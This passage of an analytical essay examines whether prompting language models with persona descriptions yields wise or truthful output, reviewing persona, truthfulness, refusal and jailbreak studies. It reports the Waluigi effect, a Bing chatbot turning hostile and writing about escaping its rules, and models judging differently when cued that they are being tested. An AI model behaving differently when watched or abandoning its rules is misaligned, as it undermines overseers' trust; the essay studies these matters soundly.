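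The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarizes his method. One makes a mathematical model of a human brain and specifies an environment in which it spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a score for each possible world) the brain finally chooses. The goal is defined even if nobody carries out the calculation, just as the number of primes below 2^(2^100) is definite even though nobody can count them. A capable AI could try to estimate what the brain would conclude, as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes.

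Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the general form of such a goal:

U(w) = how good I would judge world w to be, after an idealized process of reflection

The AI should then choose the action a that maximizes E[U(w) | do(a)], the expected score of the world given that action.

Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves the hard work to simulated humans, when researchers could directly study how human decisions work and how to idealize them. Leaving the work to simulated humans makes sense if AI is advancing faster than philosophy, but it requires them to stay sane and well-meaning for centuries in conditions no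 one has experienced. If Smith is right about Shinger and Shcanlon, the result will also depend on whose brain is simulated.

Prompting for a wise author needs no model of a brain, and it sets a lower standard for success because a person can ignore a slightly wrong text, while an AI that maximizes a slightly wrong utility function may do great damage. But a person simulated from a brain model does reflect, at least by definition. A prompt for "my conclusions after three centuries of thought" leads the model to predict a document with that heading, and nobody who wrote such a document had thought for three centuries. Hubinger and colleagues' request for a researcher's results after a year is much closer to documents that people write.

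### Whose wisdom

People disagree about values on ordinary questions too. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' moral judgments with those of people on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The study used 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024. Because models have been trained on Reddit and tend to side with the narrator, the researchers had a model retell each dilemma in neutral terms and kept only retellings that no longer resembled forum posts. They then asked ten models to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and measured the gap between the share of people who found the behavior acceptable and the share of a model's answers that did. If half the people approved and a model approved in 84% of its answers, the gap was 34 percentage points.

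The best individual models, all from OpenAI, had an average gap of about 25 points. Pooling different models' answers reduced it to 22. The models did well where people agreed, but the gap for the OpenAI models rose to about 34 points where people were split almost evenly. Even the best models often settled on one verdict in these cases.

The reasons also differed. Nine of the ten values that people mentioned most were also in the models' top ten, but the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

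Russo and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt to narrow the gap. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a certain age and gender did no better than using the best models without a persona. Giving the model a few values to reason with, chosen by how often people had invoked them on similar topics, reduced the gap from 22 points to 8, and from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas. Specifying an author's values therefore worked better than specifying age and gender. However, the values came from the forum's own comments, so someone had already decided whose values to use.

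These results are limited evidence about the strategy. The forum is in English and probably reflects Western norms. The models were post-trained assistants, including now-dated ones such as GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, and base models might vary more. A wise person could also reasonably disagree with a Reddit forum, so the models' failure to reproduce its members' mix of views doesn't show that their judgments were unwise.

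But a wise person's verdict depends on how she ranks values. In one of the study's examples, a parent of two who can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school asks whether it is all right to refuse. Some judges put the children first, and others thought that family should help with a once-in-a-lifetime chance. People who agree with either answer could call its author wise. If a user asks only for "a wise person", the model's choice between the answers depends on whom people in the corpus called wise.

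## How far naming a persona changes what models write

A request for "a wise person" may also change the text very little. Premise 2, that a prompt can select the intended author, is the easiest of the six to test, because experimenters can add a description to a prompt, or change one word, and measure how the output changes.

A persona description might change a model's values, here meaning which of the responses it can give it tends to give, such as helping with a fraud or refusing. It might also change the model's accuracy, meaning how often its answers are true. One can change without the other, since a model could refuse to help with more frauds without answering chemistry questions more accurately.

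The effect of naming a persona also depends on the kind of model. A post-trained assistant has learned to follow instructions, and "You are a lawyer" is an instruction. A base model predicts what text comes next, so the same sentence helps only as far as it is evidence about that text. Experiments on base models therefore test the strategy more directly, but most researchers have used assistants.

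### Moral and immoral persons in base models

*Are base models aligned by default?*, published online in 2026, reports one person's experiment on five Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The experiment was a response to an essay in which Harry Law argues that language models absorb human norms as they get better at predicting human text. It uses 28 short scenarios in which an AI assistant faces something questionable, usually a request. In one, a user wants an email that impersonates a bank and asks customers for their login details. Each prompt ends with "I would choose to", and some versions add "As a moral person" or "As an immoral person" before those words.

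The experimenter took the twenty most probable next tokens and added up the probabilities of verbs from two lists. For the bank email, "refuse", "decline", "warn" and "redirect" count as pro-social, and "draft", "write", "compose", "help" and "create" count as anti-social. The score is

pro-social share = p(pro-social verbs) / [ p(pro-social verbs) + p(anti-social verbs) ]

If the pro-social verbs have a probability of 0.12 and the anti-social ones 0.04, the share is 0.75, even though other words have the remaining 0.84. The table gives averages over the scenarios. The last two columns are for prompts without a description.

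| Parameters | Pro-social share, no description | Gap between "moral" and "immoral" | Probability of pro-social verbs | Probability of anti-social verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.150 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.052 | 0.107 |
| 4 billion | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.069 |
| 8 billion | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| 14 billion | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.115 | 0.035 |

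In the smallest model, the choice between "moral" and "immoral" made almost no difference. In the largest, it moved the share by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing the pair with "virtuous" and "wicked" or with "good" and "evil" gave gaps of 0.77 and 0.76, so the result doesn't depend on that particular pair of words. When the experimenter removed the scenario and left only "I would choose to", the counted verbs had a probability of about 1%, which suggests that the models were responding to the request.

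This is good evidence for a simple form of premise 2, but most of the effect in the largest model comes from the word "immoral". That model's average share for pro-social verbs was about 0.05 with "immoral", 0.76 with no description and 0.86 with "moral". The strategy depends on the increase from "moral", which was smaller in larger models. It was about 0.37 in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and only 0.10 in the one with 14 billion, which already favored pro-social verbs with no description. Law's essay would explain this by the norms that larger models absorb, but another explanation may be that Qwen3's corpus contains text by AI assistants, which often refuse such requests.

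The measure has serious weaknesses. In one scenario, a user wants to pass off a colleague's article as their own work. Without a description, the largest model has a pro-social share of 1.00, but the counted verbs make up only about 1% of the probability of the top twenty tokens. Runs of underscores, like the blanks in a school exercise, make up more than a quarter. The most likely author of that text may be someone writing an ethics worksheet, who would know the approved answer regardless of what they would do themselves. The measure can also score a model too low. When a fourteen-year-old asks how to get alcohol, the largest model has a share of 0.00 without a description, but the counted verbs have only about 2% of the probability, and "respond" and "answer", which could begin either kind of reply, aren't counted. Even a counted verb can be misleading, because "write" could continue as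 "write back and say no".

The experimenter ran the tests over a weekend, using scenarios and lists of verbs written for the purpose. He or she doubts that it is clear what it would mean for a base model to act or be aligned. The results show that moral words strongly affect the next word a large base model predicts, but not whether the text that follows would be good.

### Truthfulness as a trait of the author

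Older experiments tested whether a prompt can select a truthful author. The Professor Smith prompt comes from *TruthfulQA* (2021), in which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced a test of 817 questions about misconceptions and superstitions. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. Because "No comment" meets that standard, the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative.

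With its best prompt, the largest GPT-3 model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, but only 21% both truthfully and informatively. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87%. Lin and colleagues report that the choice of prompt had a large effect on how many answers were truthful, but not on how many were both truthful and informative. Most of the gain from the Professor Smith prompt must therefore have come from answers that avoided error by saying little, which made GPT-3 more cautious but no more useful as a source of facts.

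Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues think larger models are better at learning what people write, including superstitions. When they changed a few words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. This is encouraging for the strategy, because a model that answers ordinary trivia correctly but repeats superstitions could improve by writing as a better author. Lin and colleagues therefore expected prompts to help larger models more.

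*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* tested the idea of a truthful author on Alpaca, a model that had already been post-trained. The researchers trained it further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others on unrelated topics. Human raters judged 32% of its answers truthful before this training and 58% after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 7%. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not make its answers more truthful. Since the training answers contained no facts that would help on the test, the researchers concluded that Alpaca had switched to a generally truthful persona.

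Another explanation is that many TruthfulQA questions assume something false, so a model can do well by learning to say no. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false answers lowered it to 31%. As with the Qwen3 models, it was easier to make the simulated author worse than better. The researchers also tried putting questions with true answers in the prompt instead of training on them. Twenty examples raised truthfulness substantially but ten didn't, which agrees with the evidence from the fourteen conversations that demonstrating a character takes more text than naming one.

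They then built a toy corpus to find out when a model can learn a truthful persona. It consists of equations by several authors, using invented operators that each have a true and a false meaning. In one version, two authors use the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others do so at most 20%. In the other version, every author is truthful about some operators and not about others. Small networks trained on the first version predicted that an author who was right about some operators would be right about the rest, but networks trained on the second did not do so reliably. A prompt for a truthful author can therefore work across topics only if the corpus contains people who are truthful across topics and have something recognizable in common. The same is presumably true of prompts for careful or wise authors.

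### Expert personas and facts

The usual test with post-trained models is to tell an assistant that it is an expert and see whether it answers more questions correctly. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 personas, mostly occupations, on models from four families, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to medicine. No persona significantly improved accuracy compared with using none, and some reduced it. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, were insensitive to all 162 personas.

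Experts in the subject of the question did slightly better than other personas. Telling the model that it was talking to a lawyer worked slightly better than telling it that it was one. Accuracy rose considerably when Zheng and colleagues chose the best persona for each question after seeing the answers. When they tried to choose it beforehand, using trained classifiers and other methods, they often did no better than picking at random. We would expect this if personas mostly change the answers at random, because at least one of 162 attempts at a question with four options will usually be right by luck.

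Personas still change models' answers, though not necessarily for the better. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) also used 162 personas, on seven models and five sets of questions covering both facts and values. Since any change of wording can change an answer, they wrote thirty paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Answers varied more between personas than between paraphrases for every model and every set of questions.

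Other researchers have found expert personas more useful than Zheng and colleagues did. *Principled Personas* (2025) reports that expert personas often helped or made no difference, and only occasionally did harm. But it also found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favorite color, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested. A chemist's favorite color tells us almost nothing about how much chemistry she knows, so a model that properly inferred the author's expertise from the prompt would ignore it.

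The clearest losses in accuracy appear in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), in which Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested six models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote each persona at three lengths, from a bare label such as "You are a mathematician" to a paragraph of about 150 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. They suggest that the description puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts.

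The results for individual models show that lost knowledge can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with personas matched to the subject. On social science, where the persona was a general helpful assistant, it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the roughly 25% that a model with no knowledge would get by guessing among four options. The test scored the probability of the letters A to D, so the long persona description may have disrupted how the model chose a letter, and some of the reported loss of knowledge could instead be a problem with the answer format.

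### Refusals and tone

Hu and colleagues also wrote a "safety monitor" persona, described as an expert in spotting harmful requests who uses judgment rather than looking for keywords. They tested it on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts that try to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. With the persona, the model refused 56 of the 79 prompts (70.9%), up from 42 (53.2%). A bare label produced half the gain. Longer descriptions increased refusals more, but they also lowered MMLU scores more.

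Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate depended on the persona. On three sets of harmful requests, it refused an average of 60.3% without a persona and 67.3% with the safety monitor persona. The average over all twelve personas in the study, which included writers and mathematicians, was 59.4%. The effect varied between models, though, and Mistral-7B refused 68.4% of the JailbreakBench prompts with or without the safety monitor. None of these tests includes harmless requests, so they can't show whether the persona led to responses that reflected the judgment in its description or just made the model refuse more of everything.

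Two models trained on the reasoning of the larger model DeepSeek-R1 refused almost nothing, whatever persona they were given. Hu and colleagues believe that the reasoning examples included no safety training and that learning from them erased the safety training the models already had. They conclude that a persona can only amplify behavior that survived a model's training.

Hu and colleagues tested writing with 80 two-part questions, and a larger model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert personas raised grades by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, when asked how likely two dice are to total at least three, Mistral-7B correctly answered 35/36 without a persona. With a mathematician persona, it wrote that nine outcomes total less than three, when only one does.

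With ten questions in each category, the smaller differences could easily be chance. Mistral-7B also got lower grades with an expert persona in every category, including writing and role-play, so the division between tone and knowledge is less clear than the study's title implies. But the researchers' explanation of the science result is plausible. They say the persona added no knowledge but led to more structured answers, which the grader scored higher. Readers, like the grader, could mistake that structure for knowledge.

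### Why knowledge moves less than refusals

The arithmetic of authorship offers an explanation. Suppose a model is uncertain between two types of author, who would give a certain response with probabilities a and b. A description that raises the probability of the first type by Δw changes the probability of the response by

Δw × (a − b)

The description's effect depends on how much it says about the author and on how differently the model predicts the two types will respond.

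A description might raise the probability of a cautious author from 50% to 80%. If the model predicts that cautious authors refuse a certain request 95% of the time and others 15%, refusals would rise from 55% to 79%. The effect would be smaller on a factual question that the model gets right 72% of the time when writing as an expert and 68% when writing as anyone else. Raising the probability of an expert from 50% to 80% would raise accuracy only from 70% to 71.2%.

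The two types differ so much on refusals because the model can write either response well, and the description only has to indicate which one is wanted. On a factual question, the model draws on the same stored knowledge whoever it writes as, and "You are a mathematician" adds no mathematics to it. An assistant also tries to answer correctly by default, which leaves little for an expert persona to improve. A persona can lower accuracy much more than it can raise it, because a model can easily write as someone who knows less than the model has learned.

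Naming a better author could correct errors that a model makes by imitating someone who is wrong. If a model knows that breaking a mirror doesn't affect anyone's luck but writes as someone superstitious, a more careful author should give the right answer. Changing the author won't help if the model never learned the answer or can't do the calculation. The TruthfulQA questions were chosen to produce errors of imitation, and even there the better prompt mostly made GPT-3 say less. This account applies fully only to a model that predicts authors, and it doesn't explain why a persona would lower accuracy below the default. The effect of irrelevant details suggests that distraction is part of the reason.

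Hu and colleagues conclude that a system should use a persona only where it helps. They trained an addition to each model that imitates the persona's better answers, and a switch that turns the addition on or off for each request. In Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the addition for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of the safety prompts. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, and refusals rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, about half the gain from the safety monitor prompt.

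A switch is less useful when the same text needs both good values and accuracy. Someone who asks for a careful toxicologist's review of a solvent wants it to be both cautious and correct. If the description improves the tone but not the knowledge, the review will contain the same errors, and readers will be more likely to trust them.

### Stated values and chosen actions

A persona may change the values a model states without changing how the model acts. In *Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, Schnell (2026) assigned the post-trained model Gemma 4 26B scores from 1 to 5 on courage, temperance, justice and wisdom. He tested forty such profiles on 616 scenarios, each about one value, such as honesty, in one setting, such as work. In one prompt, the model stated how far it agreed with the value.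 In another, it chose among six actions, three that expressed the value and three that went against it.

In the thesis, "alignment" means that a model's chosen action matches its stated value, so a model that disapproves of honesty and lies counts as aligned. Schnell measured alignment with an F1 score, which rises when the model both endorses a value and acts on it, and falls when the two don't match. The F1 score was 81.1% without a profile and 80.2% with profiles he classed as balanced, whose four scores are fairly even and not too low. It fell to 21.5% with low-virtue profiles.

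He also measured the gap in strength between the model's stated agreement and its action. Balanced profiles reduced this gap by about a fifth. He concludes that training fixes the direction of the model's choices, and that a virtue profile can only change how strongly the model acts on them.

The fall to 21.5% is compatible with this because telling Gemma that it lacked virtue changed its questionnaire answers far more than the direction of its choices. With low-virtue profiles, the model rejected the value but chose an action that expressed it in 61.7% of the scenarios, compared with 8.8% without a profile. Together with the F1 scores, these figures imply that its stated agreement with the values fell from about 82% of scenarios to about 11%, while the share in which it chose an action expressing the value stayed at about 71%.

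This supports Schnell's view that the direction of the choices was hard to change, but casts doubt on his claim about strength. The model strongly agreed with most values to begin with, so a profile could reduce the distance by making its stated agreement less extreme, without making its actions any stronger.

Profiles with moderate virtue scores gave the best results. A virtue score of 5, the maximum, brought no more consistency than a score of 3. The test covered only one model at one setting, which is weak evidence, and four numbers describe a person poorly. Still, a user who checks a persona by asking about its values could be badly misled about what it will choose.

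### From one word to a long task

Nearly all of this evidence comes from very short outputs. The Qwen3 test measures one token, Schnell's model chose one letter, and MMLU answers are also single letters. TruthfulQA answers are a sentence long, and Lin and colleagues warn that the benchmark doesn't cover long texts or extended conversations. The longest outputs come from the 80 two-part questions.

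The strategy's more ambitious uses require a persona to last through a report or a year's research. In a long text, as in the programmer example, the model's own writing soon becomes stronger evidence about the author than the opening. Careful first pages could sustain the persona better than any label, but a few careless paragraphs could end it. A test of a single word can't show which happens more often, or whether an effect grows or fades over fifty pages.

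The tests of values also give the model information that it would have to work out for itself in high-stakes work. The phishing scenario describes the email as impersonating a bank, and Schnell's prompts list possible actions. In one of the Qwen3 scenarios, an assistant is helping a user fix some code and notices that the tool collects personal data from private profiles to sell. The model only has to predict whether the assistant stops or continues. In a real project, nobody would point out the problem, and a careful programmer would be valuable mainly because she would notice it herself.

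## The objection that the model predicts imagined virtue

A prompt can change a model's output a great deal and still make it predict the wrong kind of author. According to premise 3, the model predicts how a wise or careful person really writes. The objection to this premise has three steps:

1. Texts that announce a wise author are often fiction, parody, advertising or hagiography (an admirer's account of a saint or hero).
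2. A predictor that reads such an announcement will continue the text as the writers of those texts would.
3. The user therefore gets what those writers imagined wisdom to be.

The first step is plausible, since people who give good advice seldom introduce themselves as wise, while novelists and advertisers often have to tell readers that a character is. The second follows from how many writers of each kind there are. The third depends on how much the novelists and advertisers know about wisdom.

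### The storyteller's share

Suppose wise authors wrote 2% of a corpus, ordinary authors 90% and storytellers 8%. "Storyteller" here means anyone who writes in the voice of a wise figure they have invented or embellished, including parodists, advertisers and admirers. A user prompts the model with a short introduction that describes the author as famous for wise advice. Publishers like to add such introductions to texts by wise authors, so 20% of those texts open with one, compared with 0.1% of texts by ordinary authors and 10% of texts by storytellers.

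| Author | Share of corpus | Probability of the prompt | Product | Share after the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0040 | 31% |
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 7% |
| Storyteller | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.0080 | 62% |

The prompt makes a wise author about fifteen times as likely as before, but a storyteller is still twice as likely as a wise author. If wise authors give good advice 90% of the time, ordinary authors 60% and storytellers 50%, the prompt raises the share of good advice only from 60% to 63%.

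Storytellers wrote four times as much of this corpus as wise authors did. A wise author is therefore the better guess only if the prompt is more than four times as likely to precede a wise author's writing as a storyteller's. The introduction is only twice as likely to, so a storyteller is still the better guess. Adding more praise will make a wise author even less likely if storytellers use praise more freely than publishers do.

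The user can easily spot some storytellers. If the continuation begins with an old man stroking his beard, she can throw it away and sample again. But an advertiser's text may look just like a wise person's advice, and she would probably keep it.

### Two prompts for a full solution

Hubinger and colleagues encountered this problem in an informal test of text-davinci-003, a post-trained model of the GPT-3.5 generation. They gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and took the most probable token at every step. The model wrote that there is unfortunately no single solution, then made general remarks about defining an AI system's goals. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), the model wrote the introduction to a report that claims to present a full solution.

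The first continuation is a reasonable prediction for a paper with that title. The label changed what the likely author claims to have done. Hubinger and colleagues say the second output at least seems to be a real attempt, but the sample they print only outlines what the report will discuss and offers no solution. They point out that a user who gets such a text knows the model has predicted an article claiming to solve alignment, but not whether the article is the model's best attempt. The label may have made the author more likely to be a competent researcher, or more likely to be someone imitating a research report, and the sample is consistent with both.

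The pair is also weak evidence about base models. The researchers printed their first attempt with each prompt rather than selecting results, but this gives only one continuation per prompt. OpenAI had also already post-trained the model that produced them. At the same setting, the base model davinci mostly repeated itself or recited memorized text. The researchers report that it also did not seem to predict a real solution under that title.

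An earlier draft used a future date in place of the ARC label. Hubinger and colleagues removed that example after further tests made them doubt that the date had a real effect. They asked a slightly older model, text-davinci-002, whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. The model often classified an article as authentic with an earlier date but not with a date after 2022, as if it treated texts from the future as fiction. But it could also classify an article as inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic when dated 2100. It classified as authentic a report of Democratic success in midterm elections in years that had no midterms, and one about snowy weather in New York in July. The researchers believe only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. If it does, it was still poor at identifying which texts were authentic.

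### Extravagant praise

Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-Post)*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that extreme praise in a prompt makes a model's answers worse. Many prompts first praise a character and then have someone ask the character a question. Moderate praise should help, because on the internet a reply is more likely to be correct if the text has described the speaker as smart and honest. But if a prompt describes Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, a computer of unlimited power and perfect honesty, the narrator is probably writing fiction, because no real person fits this description, and fictional geniuses often make foolish mistakes.

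A user might add that the story is completely true. Nardo replies that this sentence is also part of the text, so the model can treat it as part of the fiction. This is another instance of the problem with observation conditionals. The film *Fargo*, for example, opens by falsely claiming to be a true story.

The storyteller calculation supports Nardo's reasoning. If publishers introduce a wise author as having an IQ of 9,000 with probability 0.00001, and storytellers do so with probability 0.001, a storyteller becomes 400 times as likely as a wise author.

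It is less certain that real models behave this way. Nardo reports no measurements comparing Jane with a more modest character, and almost any character could answer the sample question, about the capital of France. Schnell's results with maximum virtue scores and Hu and colleagues' results with longer expert descriptions loosely fit the argument, but neither study varied how believable the praise was. A direct test would ask a base model the same hard questions with increasing praise of the character, to see whether accuracy rises and then falls.

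### Whether a good character invites its opposite

The essay takes its title from a more controversial claim. Luigi is a hero in Nintendo's video games, and Waluigi is his villainous counterpart. According to Nardo, once developers have trained a model to have a desirable property, users can more easily get it to show the opposite one. The essay applies the same reasoning to characters that a prompt describes, and gives three explanations:

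- Rules tend to appear near violations. If a forum forbids a topic, some of its users have probably been discussing it, so a rule in a prompt is evidence that someone will break it.
- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing the description takes very little. Once a prompt has specified a polite, honest and law-abiding adviser, a few changes of sign produce the opposite.
- Stories pair heroes with opponents who reverse their traits. The LessWrong entry *waluigi effect* also mentions plots in which a character turns out to have been evil all along.

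Nardo also conjectured that a bad character stays once it has appeared. For example, a rude character can be polite for a while, so no number of polite replies rules it out, but one rude reply rules out a character who is always polite. By this reasoning, a long enough conversation should end with the rude character.

This conclusion is wrong for a perfect predictor. Suppose a character has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being a pretender, and a pretender has a 5% chance of revealing itself in each reply, after which it stays bad. Each good reply is slight evidence that the character is not a pretender, so after twenty good replies the probability that it is one has fallen below 4%. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that it ever turns bad is at most 10%, the initial probability of a pretender.

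If the model can read only the last twenty replies, however, the probability of a pretender never falls much below 4%, and a conversation of 1,000 replies has about an 86% chance of turning bad. This is less of a problem for current models, which can read much longer conversations at once. In the discussion below the essay, Nardo withdrew the claim that the change is inevitable. A rude reply also doesn't fully rule out a good character, because fiction contains gruff characters who turn out to be kind.

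Nardo's evidence comes mainly from Microsoft's Bing chatbot and from jailbreak prompts. In the Bing transcripts Nardo cites from early 2023, the chatbot turned hostile and never became friendly again. But users published these conversations because they were striking, so they are weak evidence of how often this happened. Jailbreaks show that training did not remove the bad behavior, but not that training made it easier to get, since a base model will often continue a harmful text without any trick. *waluigi effect* adds purported screenshots in which the Bing chatbot, asked for a story about itself, wrote about a chatbot that wanted to be free of its rules, though most human writers would probably have used the same plot.

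*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls the effect an empirical phenomenon and gives a formal mechanism for it, in which a model's behavior combines the probabilities of several personas. The mechanism explains how the effect could arise, but not how common it is. By contrast, *thoughts on the waluigi effect* argues that training for a simple property will not make its opposite easier to get if the corpus already contains both. This seems right, because a model that has learned from many rude texts doesn't need a description of politeness to produce rudeness. If so, the effect is more likely when a persona combines traits in an unusual way, as idealized personas often do.

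To establish the effect, researchers would need to test whether the same push toward bad conduct works better after a description of a good character than without one. The Qwen3 experiment did not test this, because its prompts never described a good character before using the word "immoral".

### Stories in which the good character falls

A character can also be good at the start and become bad because of the plot. Marks and colleagues suggest that a model might simulate a whole story with the assistant as one of its characters, and that the story might go in an unwelcome direction. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher slowly becomes a drug lord. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, a soldier does not know that his captors have conditioned him to kill. Any plan to corrupt the assistant in such a story would belong to the implied author, not to the assistant, so asking the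 assistant about its intentions would not reveal the danger.

A character's good conduct is much weaker evidence against a later moral fall than against the character only pretending to be good. Suppose 10% of the stories that could follow a prompt are tragedies in which the hero behaves well for fifty pages and then falls. The first fifty pages look the same in these stories as in the others, so after fifty good pages the probability of a tragedy is still 10%.

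Marks and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not think current observations settle whether assistants work this way. The risk probably depends on the type of text. An engineer's report on a cracked wall has no plot, but if an AI agent working under pressure discovers a secret that its employer wants to hide, the record of its work resembles a thriller. Users can reduce the resemblance by leaving dramatic material out of the prompt, including emphatic statements that the character would never do wrong.

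### Three gaps between the output and a wise author

One gap arises because a character can know no more than its writer. Marks and colleagues give the example of a character who says water boils at 50°C. The writer may have intended the mistake or may not know the right temperature. A model that has learned the right temperature should still predict the mistake if the likely writer would make it.

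Writers can also hide their limits, because they control how the story turns out. A brilliant doctor on television notices one odd symptom, names a rare disease and is right because the writer decided so. Suppose everyone with the rare disease has the symptom, but only 1 in 100,000 people has the disease. A common infection affects 1 in 100 people and causes the symptom in 1% of them. A patient with the symptom is then ten times as likely to have the infection, so a good doctor would start there. A model predicting the television doctor would name the rare disease, which is worse advice but sounds more impressive.

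A second gap is between wise-sounding prose and good judgment. A self-help author can write calmly, admit uncertainty and still give bad advice, even without inventing a character. A model can learn tone from examples more easily than it can learn judgment, so a prompt that asks for wisdom may change only the tone.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for this gap. It had 20 language models judge whether to start a war in 32 scenarios, with and without a brief cue that this was an alignment test. The cue lowered their average willingness by 13.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also changed which facts influenced the answers, mainly by making the chance of success and support at home matter less. Some models gave no more weight to civilian harm than before, so the lower scores alone don't show that the cue made all the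 models more humane.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that a label can even lead a model to give a wrong answer after stating the right one. The study repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment from the 1950s, in which many people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the group had given it. No model conformed unless the prompt named the experiment. With the name included, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B began to conform, in some cases stating the correct line and then choosing the group's answer anyway, but two Llama models did not change. Apparently, gpt-oss-120B was reproducing the result that people write about when they discuss the experiment. The word "wise" could similarly lead a model to reproduce popular ideas of wisdom, although neither study tested a persona.

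The third gap remains even when the prompt selects a real and wise author, because the model may predict that author badly. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) measured this in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* by fine-tuning GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and comparing its answers with his. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. The 425 participants tried to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

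The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and the 98 participants without this background did little better than chance.

The model clearly learned a lot about how Dennett writes. Still, the experts' wrong choices were spread over four machine answers per question, so each machine answer got about 12% of their choices on average, compared with 51% for Dennett's. The experts were also judging whether an answer sounded like Dennett, not whether it was good or whether he would have accepted it. They had his real answer in front of them and still missed it about half the time. Someone using the strategy has no real answer to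 compare with, so errors would be harder to notice. A newer model would presumably imitate him better than GPT-3 did, which could make the remaining errors even harder to find.

### How a prompt could select a real author

The most practical reply to the objection is to put a sample of the author's work in the prompt instead of praise. Suppose the prompt is the first page of a piece of careful advice. Wise authors write such a page with a probability of 0.05, ordinary authors with 0.0005 and storytellers with 0.002. The probability for storytellers is low because a page of good reasoning is harder to fake than a description of a sage. With the same corpus as before, the probability that a wise author wrote the page is now 62%, compared with 28% for an ordinary author and 10% for a storyteller.

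*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) offers some support for preferring substance to labels. It tested models trained on documents about a charter, a set of rules for how an AI system should behave. Reminding the models to follow the charter by name did not significantly increase how often they followed it, but giving them its full description did. The support is indirect, because a list of rules is not a sample of someone's work.

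A page that shows the author's work largely closes the first gap, because a storyteller is unlikely to have written it. It also narrows the second if it contains reasoning that only someone with good judgment would produce. But the user has to recognize such reasoning, and if she mistakes an imitation for it, the model will continue the imitation. She could avoid this by using published work from someone with a good record, but the model would still have to predict that person's answer to a new question, as it did with Dennett.

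Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding more observations to the prompt. They imagine a post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be a serious work or an April Fools' joke. The prompt could also show that the post was online on several days and was not published on April 1, that other sources analyzed it in technical detail, and that researchers endorsed it with cryptographic signatures.

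In the storyteller example, praise left the odds of a wise author to a storyteller at 1 to 2. If each new observation is three times as likely to accompany a wise author's text as a storyteller's, three of them change the odds to 27 to 2, or a 93% chance of a wise author if we ignore ordinary authors. But this assumes that the observations are independent, and a novelist who invents one review can easily invent two more. If the second and third observations add nothing, the odds are only 3 to 2. Signatures are harder for a novelist to forge, but the user can't forge them either, and can't get real ones from researchers because the textbook doesn't exist.

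Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a model may treat a set of very unlikely observations as a prompt and continue it by writing more of the prompt. They still expect confusion with fiction to be a minor problem in the long run. Adding observations can close the first gap, but it helps with the second only when the observations depend on the quality of the work, such as a detailed technical analysis rather than a celebrity's endorsement. If the work is exceptionally good, these observations may also suggest that an AI wrote it.

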